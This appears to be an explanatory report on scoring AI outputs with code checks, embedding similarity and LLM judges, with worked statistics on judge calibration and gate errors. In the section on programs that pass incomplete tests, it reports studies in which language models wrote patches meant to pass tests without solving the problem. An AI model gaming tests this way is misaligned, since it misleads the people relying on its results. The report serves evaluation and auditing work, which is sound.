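# Scoring AI outputs with deterministic checks, embedding similarity and LLM judges, and calibrating the judges against human labels

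## Scorers, human labels and gates

Large language models (LLMs) produce free text, which can differ each time they run the same request. Developers who build products on them therefore run each version on many inputs and score the outputs. Human verdicts usually serve as the standard, but people are slow and expensive, so teams use software for most of the scoring. A *scorer* is any procedure that turns an output into a score or a verdict. *Standard Scorers*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software, uses the word in roughly this sense. Other developers write "grader" or "evaluator".

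Three kinds of automatic scorer are in common use, and a single output can show how they differ. In this invented example, an online shop's refund assistant answers each request with a machine-readable record, containing the order number and the refund amount, and a written explanation for the customer. A customer bought a $40 kettle and a $60 lamp in order 4471 and has sent back the kettle. The assistant's record gives order 4471 and $40. Its explanation reads, "We have refunded $40 for your kettle. The money will reach your card within 14 working days." The limit in the shop's policy is 5 working days, so the explanation contains one error.

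A *deterministic check* is a scorer written in code that always gives the same verdict for the same output. Here the code reads the record, looks up order 4471, confirms that it contains the returned kettle and compares the amount with the price, and the record passes. Comparing the fields rather than the raw characters helps because, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out, two records in JSON, a standard data format, can be equivalent even if their spacing or field order differs. The check covers only what somebody wrote a rule for. Nobody at this shop wrote a rule about payment times in the explanation, so the 14 days stated there are not checked.

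*Embedding similarity* is the closeness of two texts after a model has turned each into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The model's training places texts of similar meaning in similar directions, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* uses it to test whether a shop's question-answering bot gives answers with similar vectors when a question about the return policy is phrased in different ways. For the kettle, the shop can compare the explanation with a model answer: "Your $40 refund for the kettle is on its way and will be on your card within 5 working days." Suppose the cosine is 0.93 (an invented figure). The shop needs a pass threshold to turn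 that score into a verdict. If the threshold is 0.80, the explanation passes even though its deadline is wrong, because the two texts are about the same thing and use nearly the same words.

Deterministic checks and embedding similarity are worth keeping separate because they fail in very different ways. A check on the amount tests a condition that someone can state in a sentence, while cosine similarity measures resemblance. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders*, for example, classifies text similarity as deterministic because an algorithm rather than an LLM does the comparison, which is fair as far as repeatability goes.

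An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Its prompt contains the customer's request, the assistant's output, scoring instructions and often supporting text. The judge may return a label, a number or a preference between two candidates. If the shop's prompt includes the refund policy and asks whether the explanation states the correct payment time, the judge has enough information to reject an explanation that says 14 days, but whether it does so has to be tested. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists flexibility and nuance as strengths of LLM judges, and lists as weaknesses that they are non-deterministic, cost more than code and require calibration against human graders. The same guide outlines a test for a refund agent that combines code checks with an LLM judge. Code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and processed a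 refund of at most $100, and the judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

### References, rubrics and human labels

A *reference* is an answer known to be right, with which a scorer compares the output. The shop's model answer about the kettle is one, and so is the price in the order database. In OpenAI's *Graders*, exact string comparison, cosine similarity and judging by a model all appear as ways of comparing an output with a reference answer, each with a result that normally lies between 0 and 1. (The types have outlasted the product: OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its own evaluation service and directed users to another tool.)

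References work best where there is one right answer. A good explanation to a customer can be worded in many ways, so for such outputs teams write a *rubric*, the criteria that they give to the person or model that scores. "The explanation names the item, the amount and the payment time in the current policy" is a better rubric than "The explanation is good" because two people who apply it to the same explanation are likely to reach the same verdict.

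A *human label* is a person's verdict, used as the standard for a scorer. That standard is weaker when people disagree. In an example from Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, two designers rate whether something is "playful", but one looks for creative language and the other for bright colours. A judge built on both sets of labels reproduces their disagreement. The guide advises treating each disagreement as a fault in the rubric and rewriting the rubric until the experts agree on what passes. It measures agreement as the share of cases on which two people give the same label. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

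### What 200 labels reveal about a judge

Suppose that people label 200 outputs of the invented refund assistant and find 160 acceptable and 40 unacceptable. The judge scores the same 200 outputs without access to the labels. It passes 152 of the 160 acceptable outputs and 14 of the 40 unacceptable ones. Outputs that carry both a human label and the judge's verdict form a *calibration set*, and a two-by-two table holds everything the set has to offer about a pass-or-reject judge:

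| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label acceptable | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| People label unacceptable | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The judge makes 22 mistakes. Fourteen are *false passes*, unacceptable outputs that it passes, and eight are *false rejections*, acceptable outputs that it rejects. Four figures follow from the table:

- *Sensitivity*, the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes: 152 / 160 = 0.95.
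- *Specificity*, the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge rejects: 26 / 40 = 0.65.
- *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the two: (0.95 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.80.
- *Youden's J*, their sum minus 1: 0.95 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.60. It is 0 for a scorer that carries no information and 1 for a perfect one.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the human label, is 178 / 200 = 0.89. This is higher than every figure in the list except sensitivity, but it is the least useful of them. A "judge" that passed every output without reading it would have an accuracy of 0.80, because 160 of the 200 outputs are acceptable, but its J would be 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge that accepts most answers may look accurate when most answers are correct, even though it separates good answers from bad ones poorly. Accuracy also depends on the mix of outputs. If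 the 200 outputs had contained 100 of each kind, the same judge would have made about 5 false rejections and 35 false passes, and its accuracy would have dropped to 0.80. Its sensitivity and specificity would not have changed, because each is calculated from one class only.

This kind of imbalance is not rare. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports LLM judges that recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have a J of 0.21.

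*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a judge scores two versions of a product, the measured difference in pass rate is the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose a new version of the refund assistant raises the true share of acceptable outputs from 80% to 90%. The judge's pass rate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.83 on the old version and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.89 on the new one, so the ten-point improvement is measured as six points.

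Sensitivity and specificity depend on which class counts as "positive". In this report, positive means acceptable. Safety work often treats violations as positive instead, because they are the rare events of interest. In one example from Collot and colleagues, a judge catches 76% of violations and clears 85% of harmless outputs. They write that as sensitivity 0.76 and specificity 0.85, but with "acceptable" as the positive class the two figures swap. J is 0.61 either way, and balanced accuracy also stays the same. Precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, does change, because swapping the classes changes which verdicts it covers.

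### Scores without a threshold

The table needs verdicts, but cosine similarity and many judges produce numbers. Before you choose a threshold, it helps to know whether the scores rank good outputs above bad ones at all. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a random acceptable output scores above a random unacceptable one, with ties counted as half.

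AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable output, in which the acceptable output scores higher. In an invented example, three acceptable outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unacceptable outputs score 0.7 and 0.3, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The acceptable output scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

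Changing the threshold that turns scores into verdicts changes which mistakes the scorer makes. At 0.75 it rejects both bad outputs and one good one, so sensitivity is 0.67 and specificity is 1. At 0.5 it passes all three good outputs and one bad one, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.5. AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores. The refund judge gives only a pass or a rejection, so its AUROC, with ties counted as half, is just its balanced accuracy, 0.80.

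### Answer gates and release gates

A *gate* is a rule that passes or blocks something based on scores. How good the scorer must be depends heavily on what the gate blocks.

An *answer gate* decides on one output at a time, normally before the user receives it. Amazon Web Services sells one, described in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, that scores each response for whether a source text supports it and whether it answers the question. If a developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the service blocks every response that scores below 0.7 on either. hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, an entry in a practitioners' FAQ, uses "guardrail" only for checks in this position. They typically have a few milliseconds to run, which favours simple code, and teams treat each wrongly blocked answer as a bug in the product. The entry allows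 an LLM judge there only if the time budget and reliability targets permit.

A *release gate* uses a whole system's estimated pass rate to determine whether it can be released. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant. Each new build answers a bank of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133 over the study. The build goes forward only if it meets five thresholds, including task success of at least 80%. The gate rejects a build if any measure falls below 70% of its target (for task success, below 56%). Builds in between wait for an engineer. Over 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes a release gate for models used in fraud and money-laundering work that combines all three kinds of scorer. Code checks the format and required fields, cosine similarity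 compares narratives with reference answers, and a panel of LLM judges applies a rubric written by investigators. The gate sits outside the live service, so there is time for slow judges. One of the paper's tests hides model names from candidate judges to guard against *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own model's outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models.

The effect of the refund judge's 22 mistakes depends on whether it gates individual answers or whole releases. As an answer gate, the judge passes 166 explanations, of which 14 (8.4%) are unacceptable, and blocks 8 good ones. Each mistake affects a different customer, so the errors don't offset each other. A release gate uses only the judge's pass rate, which is 166 / 200 = 83%, compared with 80% from the human labels. The 8 false rejections offset 8 of the 14 false passes, and the other 6 account for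 the three-point difference. That difference could still change the decision, since with a release threshold of 82%, this version would pass on the judge's rate and fail on the human one.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

Practitioners and statisticians use "calibration" for three different jobs, often without saying which.

In practical guides, calibration mostly means revising a judge until its verdicts match human labels. Anthropic uses the word this way in its advice on agents, where it recommends calibrating judges closely with human experts so that the two diverge little. At the invented shop, someone would read the 14 false passes, notice that many contain a wrong payment time, add a line about payment times to the rubric and run the judge again.

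Statisticians more often use "calibration" to mean making scores behave as probabilities. If a judge gives 0.8 to a large batch of outputs, about 80% of them should be acceptable. If only 60% are, a fitted map can turn 0.8 into 0.6 without changing the judge. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) study a related map, from a judge's raw scores to human ratings on a five-point scale. Of the 17 mapping methods they tested, 14 brought a statistically significant improvement over the raw scores, but the median rank correlation between judge and humans was 0.494 both before and after the mapping. This is expected, because a map that never reverses the order of two scores cannot make a judge better at telling good outputs from bad. Unless such a map merges scores that used to differ, AUROC stays exactly the same.

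The term *calibration set* refers to labelled outputs used for a third job, estimating a judge's error rates so that results can be corrected. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) leave the judge unchanged. They estimate its sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also labelled, then use these rates to correct the pass rate on a larger, unlabelled test. For the refund judge, this corrects the pass rate from 83% to the true 80%. Individual verdicts do not change, so this kind of calibration is valuable for a release gate but does not directly help an answer gate. The rates have to be estimated again after any revision of the judge, since the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.65 describe the judge with its old rubric.

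## Deterministic checks

The refund assistant puts the amount in a separate field, so code can read it directly. Most model answers appear within a sentence, so a checker has to find the answer before it can compare it. Researchers have measured this most closely in mathematics, where developers use answer checkers both to score models and to reward them during training. A checker extracts the final answer, normalises it, compares it with a reference and returns a verdict. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a model writes, "So the probability is 0.5." The answer is right, but any of the four steps can still cause the checker to reject it.

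### From a sentence to a verdict

Many extractors look in one fixed place, usually a box that the model draws with a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. If the model didn't box its 0.5, such an extractor finds nothing. A looser rule, "take the last number in the text", finds 0.5 here, but it would return 2 if the model had added "I checked this in 2 ways". In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) put "The answer is" in front of correct answers, and three common checker configurations accepted only 28.2%, 39.6% and 48.9% of them. Xin doesn't count this as a defect, since not every checker is meant to handle whole sentences, but a team that feeds sentences to such a checker will still get wrong scores.

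Normalisation removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as spaces, formatting commands and a final full stop. If the extractor returns "0.5." and the normaliser leaves the full stop in place, the answer may be marked wrong even when the reference is 0.5. Math-Verify, a widely used library from the AI company Hugging Face, rejected the LaTeX for 1/2 when a full stop followed it, in both configurations that Xin tested.

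There are three common ways to compare. A string comparison rejects 0.5, because "1/2" and "0.5" are different characters. A numeric comparison converts both to numbers and accepts the answer if it is close enough:

|answer − reference| ≤ tolerance × |reference|

With a tolerance of 0.0001, both 0.5 and 0.50004 match a reference of 1/2. If the reference is 1/3, 0.33 fails because it is 1% too low, and somebody has to decide whether the question requires that much precision. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program such as SymPy to subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. This also works for answers that contain variables, but only if the program can parse both expressions.

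A tolerance that grows with the reference can accept wrong answers. One of the checkers in Xin's audit used the rule above. When Xin gave it whole-number answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for references below 10,000 and accepted all of them for references of 10,000 or more, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by only 0.01%. With the same rule, the invented shop would catch a one-cent error in the $40 refund for the kettle but miss it in a $200 refund, where the tolerance is two cents.

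The last step can fail too, because a checker may crash or time out before it reaches a verdict. The checker with the loose tolerance tries a string match, then the numeric rule, then SymPy. It returned a verdict on 87.3% of the correct answers it received and nothing on the other 12.7%. All of those verdicts were right. If a team's software counts crashes as rejections, crashes on correct answers lower the model's score. The same software would also give perfect specificity to a checker that crashed on every wrong answer, so it is worth reporting how often a checker reaches a verdict.

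### How often checkers reject right answers

Xin's main experiment needed no human labels. It rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false rejection. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, and acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The last column of this table, calculated from Xin's counts, compares all four configurations on the same 31,266 rewrites.

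| Checker | Accepted, of the kinds it claims to handle | Accepted, of all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 87% |
| String match, then numeric rule, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

The two Math-Verify rows are the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Two teams could therefore both report using Math-Verify and get very different scores for the same model. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default setting, and a few lines of code could fix most of these. The string normaliser did worse on rewrites that swap fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and rejected 25.4% of them.

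These percentages don't measure how many real answers a checker gets wrong, because models produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured that more directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 model answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label whether each one was equivalent to the reference. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model. Precision was at least 0.99, so almost every answer that passed was right. Recall (sensitivity) averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93 over the four datasets, so the checkers rejected between 7% and 14% of the right answers. One right answer they rejected was 45°, where the reference was π/4, the same angle in radians.

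On general science questions, recall was much lower than in mathematics, at 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, while precision stayed at 0.98 or above. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower figure. A checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had accepted as correct. It rejected "4.9 N·m" where the reference was "4.9 J", although the two units are equal for the work in that question. It also rejected a full sentence that gave two correct pressures.

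Gemini's verdicts are the standard here, and its errors may explain some of the disagreement, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 0.47 for Math-Verify on science questions from the dataset that Ma and colleagues built. To raise the 22.2% to that level, more than half of the answers that Gemini accepted would have to be wrong. Different models wrote the answers, so differences in the kinds of answer probably matter more. Language models recognise more of these equivalent answers than rules do, though they make other errors.

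False rejections can also distort comparisons between models. Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for answers from stronger models, which they attributed to hard questions that only strong models solve. In a hypothetical example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 76% if recall is 0.95, while a better model that answers 82% correctly scores 73.8% if recall is 0.90.

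Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the scoring code penalised "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and it ran with less restrictive software around it.

### Formats, unit tests and final states

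Code can check much more than short answers. A *schema check* tests the structure of an output. For the refund assistant, it would confirm that the record is valid JSON with an order number and a positive number for the amount. A record that wrongly refunds $60 for the kettle would still pass, so catching that mistake requires comparing the record with the order.

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Most benchmarks for coding models use unit tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model's patch (its change to the code) counts as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before.

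A *state check* tests what a model changed rather than what it wrote. In an example from Anthropic, an agent tells the user that a flight is booked, and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the kettle, the shop's code would check that the payments database contains exactly one new refund on order 4471, for $40 and marked as processed. A check for at least one refund would pass an assistant that had refunded the customer twice. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a fixed sequence of steps, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect.

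All of these checks take little compute. Xin produced 307,420 verdicts on five machines without GPUs. The checks are also repeatable as long as the software around them stays the same. Xin had to stick to one version of a parsing library because the checkers behave differently with other versions. Anyone who can read the code can also see why an output failed. If they find "96.12" among the rejected answers, they can trace the rejection to one line and change that line, which is much harder with an LLM judge that gives a different reason each time.

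The main limit of deterministic checks is that a pass certifies only the property that the code tests, which is how the kettle's 14-day deadline got through. Even checks of formal proofs have this limit. Lean is a language in which software can check mathematical proofs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

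### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Unit tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program may pass them all. Liu, Xia and colleagues studied this problem in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), using HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with about ten tests each. One task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program passed every original test even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order.

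The team generated more inputs, until each task had 764 tests on average, and compared every program's results with those of a reference solution. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Across the 26 models, the largest relative drop was 19.3% with one attempt per task and 28.9% with 100. The extra tests also changed the ranking. On the original tests, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2%, and another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, scored 71.3%. On the extended tests, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%.

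A program that fails an extra test isn't always wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined this on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, which has about 3 tests per task. An extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a small model, and of those that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones, a figure Gupta and Joshi also cite. Zhang then trained the model with the original tests as the reward and audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs that the task rules out.

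The original tests accept many wrong programs, but the raw 15.30% overstates how many. Rerunning the tests doesn't average out these errors as it would random ones, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested SWE-bench Verified for false passes. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference patch, mostly by running both on the same inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, a patch that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). Gupta and Joshi give 28.5%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The November 2026 revision excludes three tasks on which the only passing patches were the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the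 average over three runs was 57.8%.

These rates depend on how hard someone tries to fool the tests, and a patch that behaved differently from the reference was not necessarily wrong. With Sonnet 4, the tests for only 8.2% of tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the bug report. Rajan also examined 873 patches from an open coding agent's training data that had passed their tests but whose text differed from the reference fix. A model reviewed the evidence and judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. Other models that repeated the review put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labelled any of the cases. These shares are probably a better guide to ordinary outputs than the rates from deliberate attacks.

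### Errors in the reference

The extended HumanEval tests compare programs with reference solutions, but Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 (11%) of the original solutions. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten should check whether a date is valid, but it rejects the 31st of every month because its author left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed the mistake. New tests based on this solution would have rejected correct programs on dates such as 31 December, so the team rewrote the reference solutions before generating more tests.

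A wrong reference value can make a check reject correct outputs and pass incorrect ones. Suppose the invented shop's check takes the kettle's price from the current catalogue instead of from the order, and the price has dropped to $35 since the order was placed. The check rejects the correct refund of $40 and passes an incorrect refund of $35. Adding more test orders won't fix this if the check still takes prices from the current catalogue.

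Sometimes the reference doesn't match the task. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work on the command line, where the agent had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it, even though the tests looked for it in one particular place. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a certain score but passed them only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. In 15 of the patches that the review in Rajan's audit judged harmless, the agent had followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

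### Which way a check errs

The mathematics checkers erred mostly by rejecting right answers, while the code tests let wrong programs through. This difference depends more on the kind of rule than on the subject. A strict matching rule errs mainly by rejecting, because an answer that matches the reference is almost certainly right, but many right answers don't match. A small set of tests errs mainly by accepting, because some wrong programs pass every test, as a right program does when the tests are valid. Changing the rule can reverse the direction of the errors. The checker with the loose tolerance accepts wrong numbers, and a test that expects a script in an unstated location rejects right programs.

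It also matters who wrote the check. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of these tests failed on the reference patch, so they would have replaced false passes with false rejections. People make this mistake too. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, although the rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test or a model.

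A team can look for both errors before it relies on a check. Anthropic recommends writing a known working solution for each task and confirming that it passes every scorer. For the kettle, the shop could also try the correct amount as 40, 40.00 and "$40", since a rejection of any of these may mean the rule is too strict. It should also try outputs that are close but wrong, such as $39.99, $60, or $40 on somebody else's order. A rule that only caps refunds at $100, like the one in Anthropic's refund example, would pass all three.

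## Embedding similarity

Rules that match words work poorly on free text. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two older measures that mostly count shared words, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Embedding similarity is meant to avoid such errors by comparing meanings. It often does, but wording still strongly affects the score.

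### From text to a cosine

An embedding model, or *encoder*, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes a vector for each token that also depends on the words around it. Most encoders reduce these vectors to a single one, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. The length of this single vector doesn't depend on the length of the text. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders, whose vectors range from 384 to 4,096 numbers in length.

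Developers usually train encoders on examples of similar and dissimilar texts, adjusting the network to give similar texts close vectors and dissimilar texts distant ones. What counts as similar therefore depends on the training examples, which is why *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) advises picking an encoder for the task rather than looking for the best one overall.

In the cosine formula, a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5:

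cosine = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) gives 0.96 again, because only the directions matter.

### Matching token by token

BERTScore keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. It computes the cosine between each token of the output and each token of the reference, and keeps the best match for each token:

- recall = the average best match over the tokens of the reference
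- precision = the average best match over the tokens of the output
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "a refund is due" and the output is "a refund is not due". In this invented example, each of the four shared words matches its counterpart at 0.95, and the best match for "not" is 0.50. Recall is 0.95, precision is (4 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.86, and F1 is about 0.90. "Not" reverses the meaning but is only one of five terms in the precision, and in a 50-word explanation it would be one of fifty. BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight, but "not" is so common that this would probably reduce its influence.

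BERTScore was still a clear improvement on counting words. It agreed better than BLEU with human ratings of individual translations, and its performance fell less when Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentences with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Its AUROC for telling paraphrases from other pairs was 0.761 on ordinary questions and 0.685 on the swapped ones. BLEU's fell from 0.707 to 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

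### From a cosine to a verdict

Many evaluation tools embed each text as one vector and apply a fixed pass threshold to the similarity between vectors. OpenAI's scorer embeds both texts with text-embedding-3-large and lets the developer set the threshold. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building LLM applications, has a similar scorer with a default threshold of 0.8.

The examples in LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* show that a wrong answer can pass this threshold of 0.8. "The sky is typically blue" scores 0.87 against a paragraph about the colour of the sky, and passes. An apology for not having enough context to answer scores 0.72 against the same paragraph, so it fails, but it would have passed at 0.7. In an example with a different encoder and a threshold of 0.6, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.92 against "The sky is blue", which would have passed at 0.8 too. LlamaIndex warns that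 a high score doesn't mean the answer is correct, because the score mainly captures relevance.

### Why a reversal can outscore a paraphrase

Negating a sentence usually adds a word and keeps the rest, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. The crudest possible embedding, a vector that counts how often each word occurs, makes the effect easy to calculate. "A refund is due" has four words, "a refund is not due" has five, and they share four:

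cosine = 4 / (√4 × √5) ≈ 0.89

With word-count vectors, "you should get your money back" has a cosine similarity of 0 to "a refund is due" because the two share no words. "A refund is not due" scores about 0.89, so a threshold of 0.8 would pass the reversal and reject the paraphrase.

Real encoders do much better on the paraphrase because their training places "refund" close to "money back", but they can still rate a reversal as more similar to the original than a paraphrase. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) compared reversed instructions with full restatements of the same instructions. Word overlap with the original, measured as shared words divided by distinct words across both texts, averaged about 0.72 for the reversals and only 0.06 for the restatements. Across nine encoder configurations and 20 original sentences, the reversal appeared to move the vector less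 than the restatement did in all 180 cases.

This result doesn't prove that encoders ignore negation, because the reversals differed from the restatements in wording as well as meaning, and either difference could explain it. Frias initially considered it a headline finding but withdrew it for this reason.

### An audit that separates meaning from wording

The audit's main design varies the two separately. Each original sentence gets four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and are either close to it in wording or distant. For "A refund is due", invented variants could be:

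| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "A refund is now due" | "You should get your money back" |
| Opposite decision | "A refund is not due" | "The shop owes you nothing" |

"Now" and "not" each add one word, so word overlap can't explain a difference between the two sentences in the left column. The audit has 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task is to tell whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other is to tell whether a constraint survives a rewrite. The nine configurations come from seven encoders, some run with more than one setting.

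When the comparison includes only close reversals and distant paraphrases, the forms that tend to occur in natural writing, AUROC is exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal scores above every paraphrase. In the other five it is at most 0.04, so reversals still score higher in nearly all pairs. With wording held fixed, AUROC for meaning ranges from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 on both tasks, so some encoders carry useful information about the decision and others carry none.

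As a control, the audit also measured how well cosine separates close from distant wording, and the AUROC was between 0.975 and 1. This is not strong evidence that cosine measures wording rather than meaning, because the close and distant variants were made to differ enormously in wording. With a much smaller difference in overlap, the median AUROC for wording was 0.72 on one task and 0.74 on the other, about the same as for meaning. In practice, wording affects cosine more than meaning does largely because wording varies so much.

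Fixed thresholds did badly. Frias tested five that are used in real software, from 0.30 to 0.95, with every configuration on both tasks. The highest of the 90 balanced accuracies was 0.700, and the median was 0.525. At its default threshold, LlamaIndex's scorer accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and its J was at most 0.175. With a J that low, a ten-point increase in the share of answers a product gets right would be measured as less than two points.

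The audit also covers one guard from a working system, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 edits that broke the meaning, all of which scored above 0.83. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a rule about patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so its sensitivity to faithful rewrites was 1, its specificity 0 and its J 0.

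A better threshold would not have fixed this guard, since balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58 even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test texts themselves. The guard did worse on two other kinds of edit than on negation. Across the two sets of edits, AUROC was 0.43 and 0.44 for negation, 0.00 and 0.13 for weakening "must" to "should", and 0.16 and 0.07 for changing a quantity or unit.

Quantities matter a lot for the invented shop, whose kettle explanation is wrong only because it gives 14 days instead of 5. Opitz and Michail tested whether closer quantities get higher similarity scores, using phrases such as "3 meters" and "7.5 meters". In the two encoders they examined most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the strings look more alike. Across all 24 encoders, the closer of two quantities got the higher similarity 68% of the time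 on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests covered metres, kilograms, litres and seconds, not dollars or working days, but there is little reason to expect much better results for those.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tried three repairs on the two sets of edits used for the guard. The second set came from a separate session that had no access to the first set or the code.

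The first repair replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the strongest in the audit. Balanced accuracy was 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second, no better than chance. Another repair added word overlap as a second input, so that the cosine threshold could be higher when the wording was close. Frias had predicted in writing that this repair would work, but its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first set and only 0.533 on the second. The last repair used a model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and its AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533.

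The word-overlap rule probably failed because the relation between wording and meaning changed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites overlapped with the original by 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and by 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A team that tested this repair only on its own texts would have released it.

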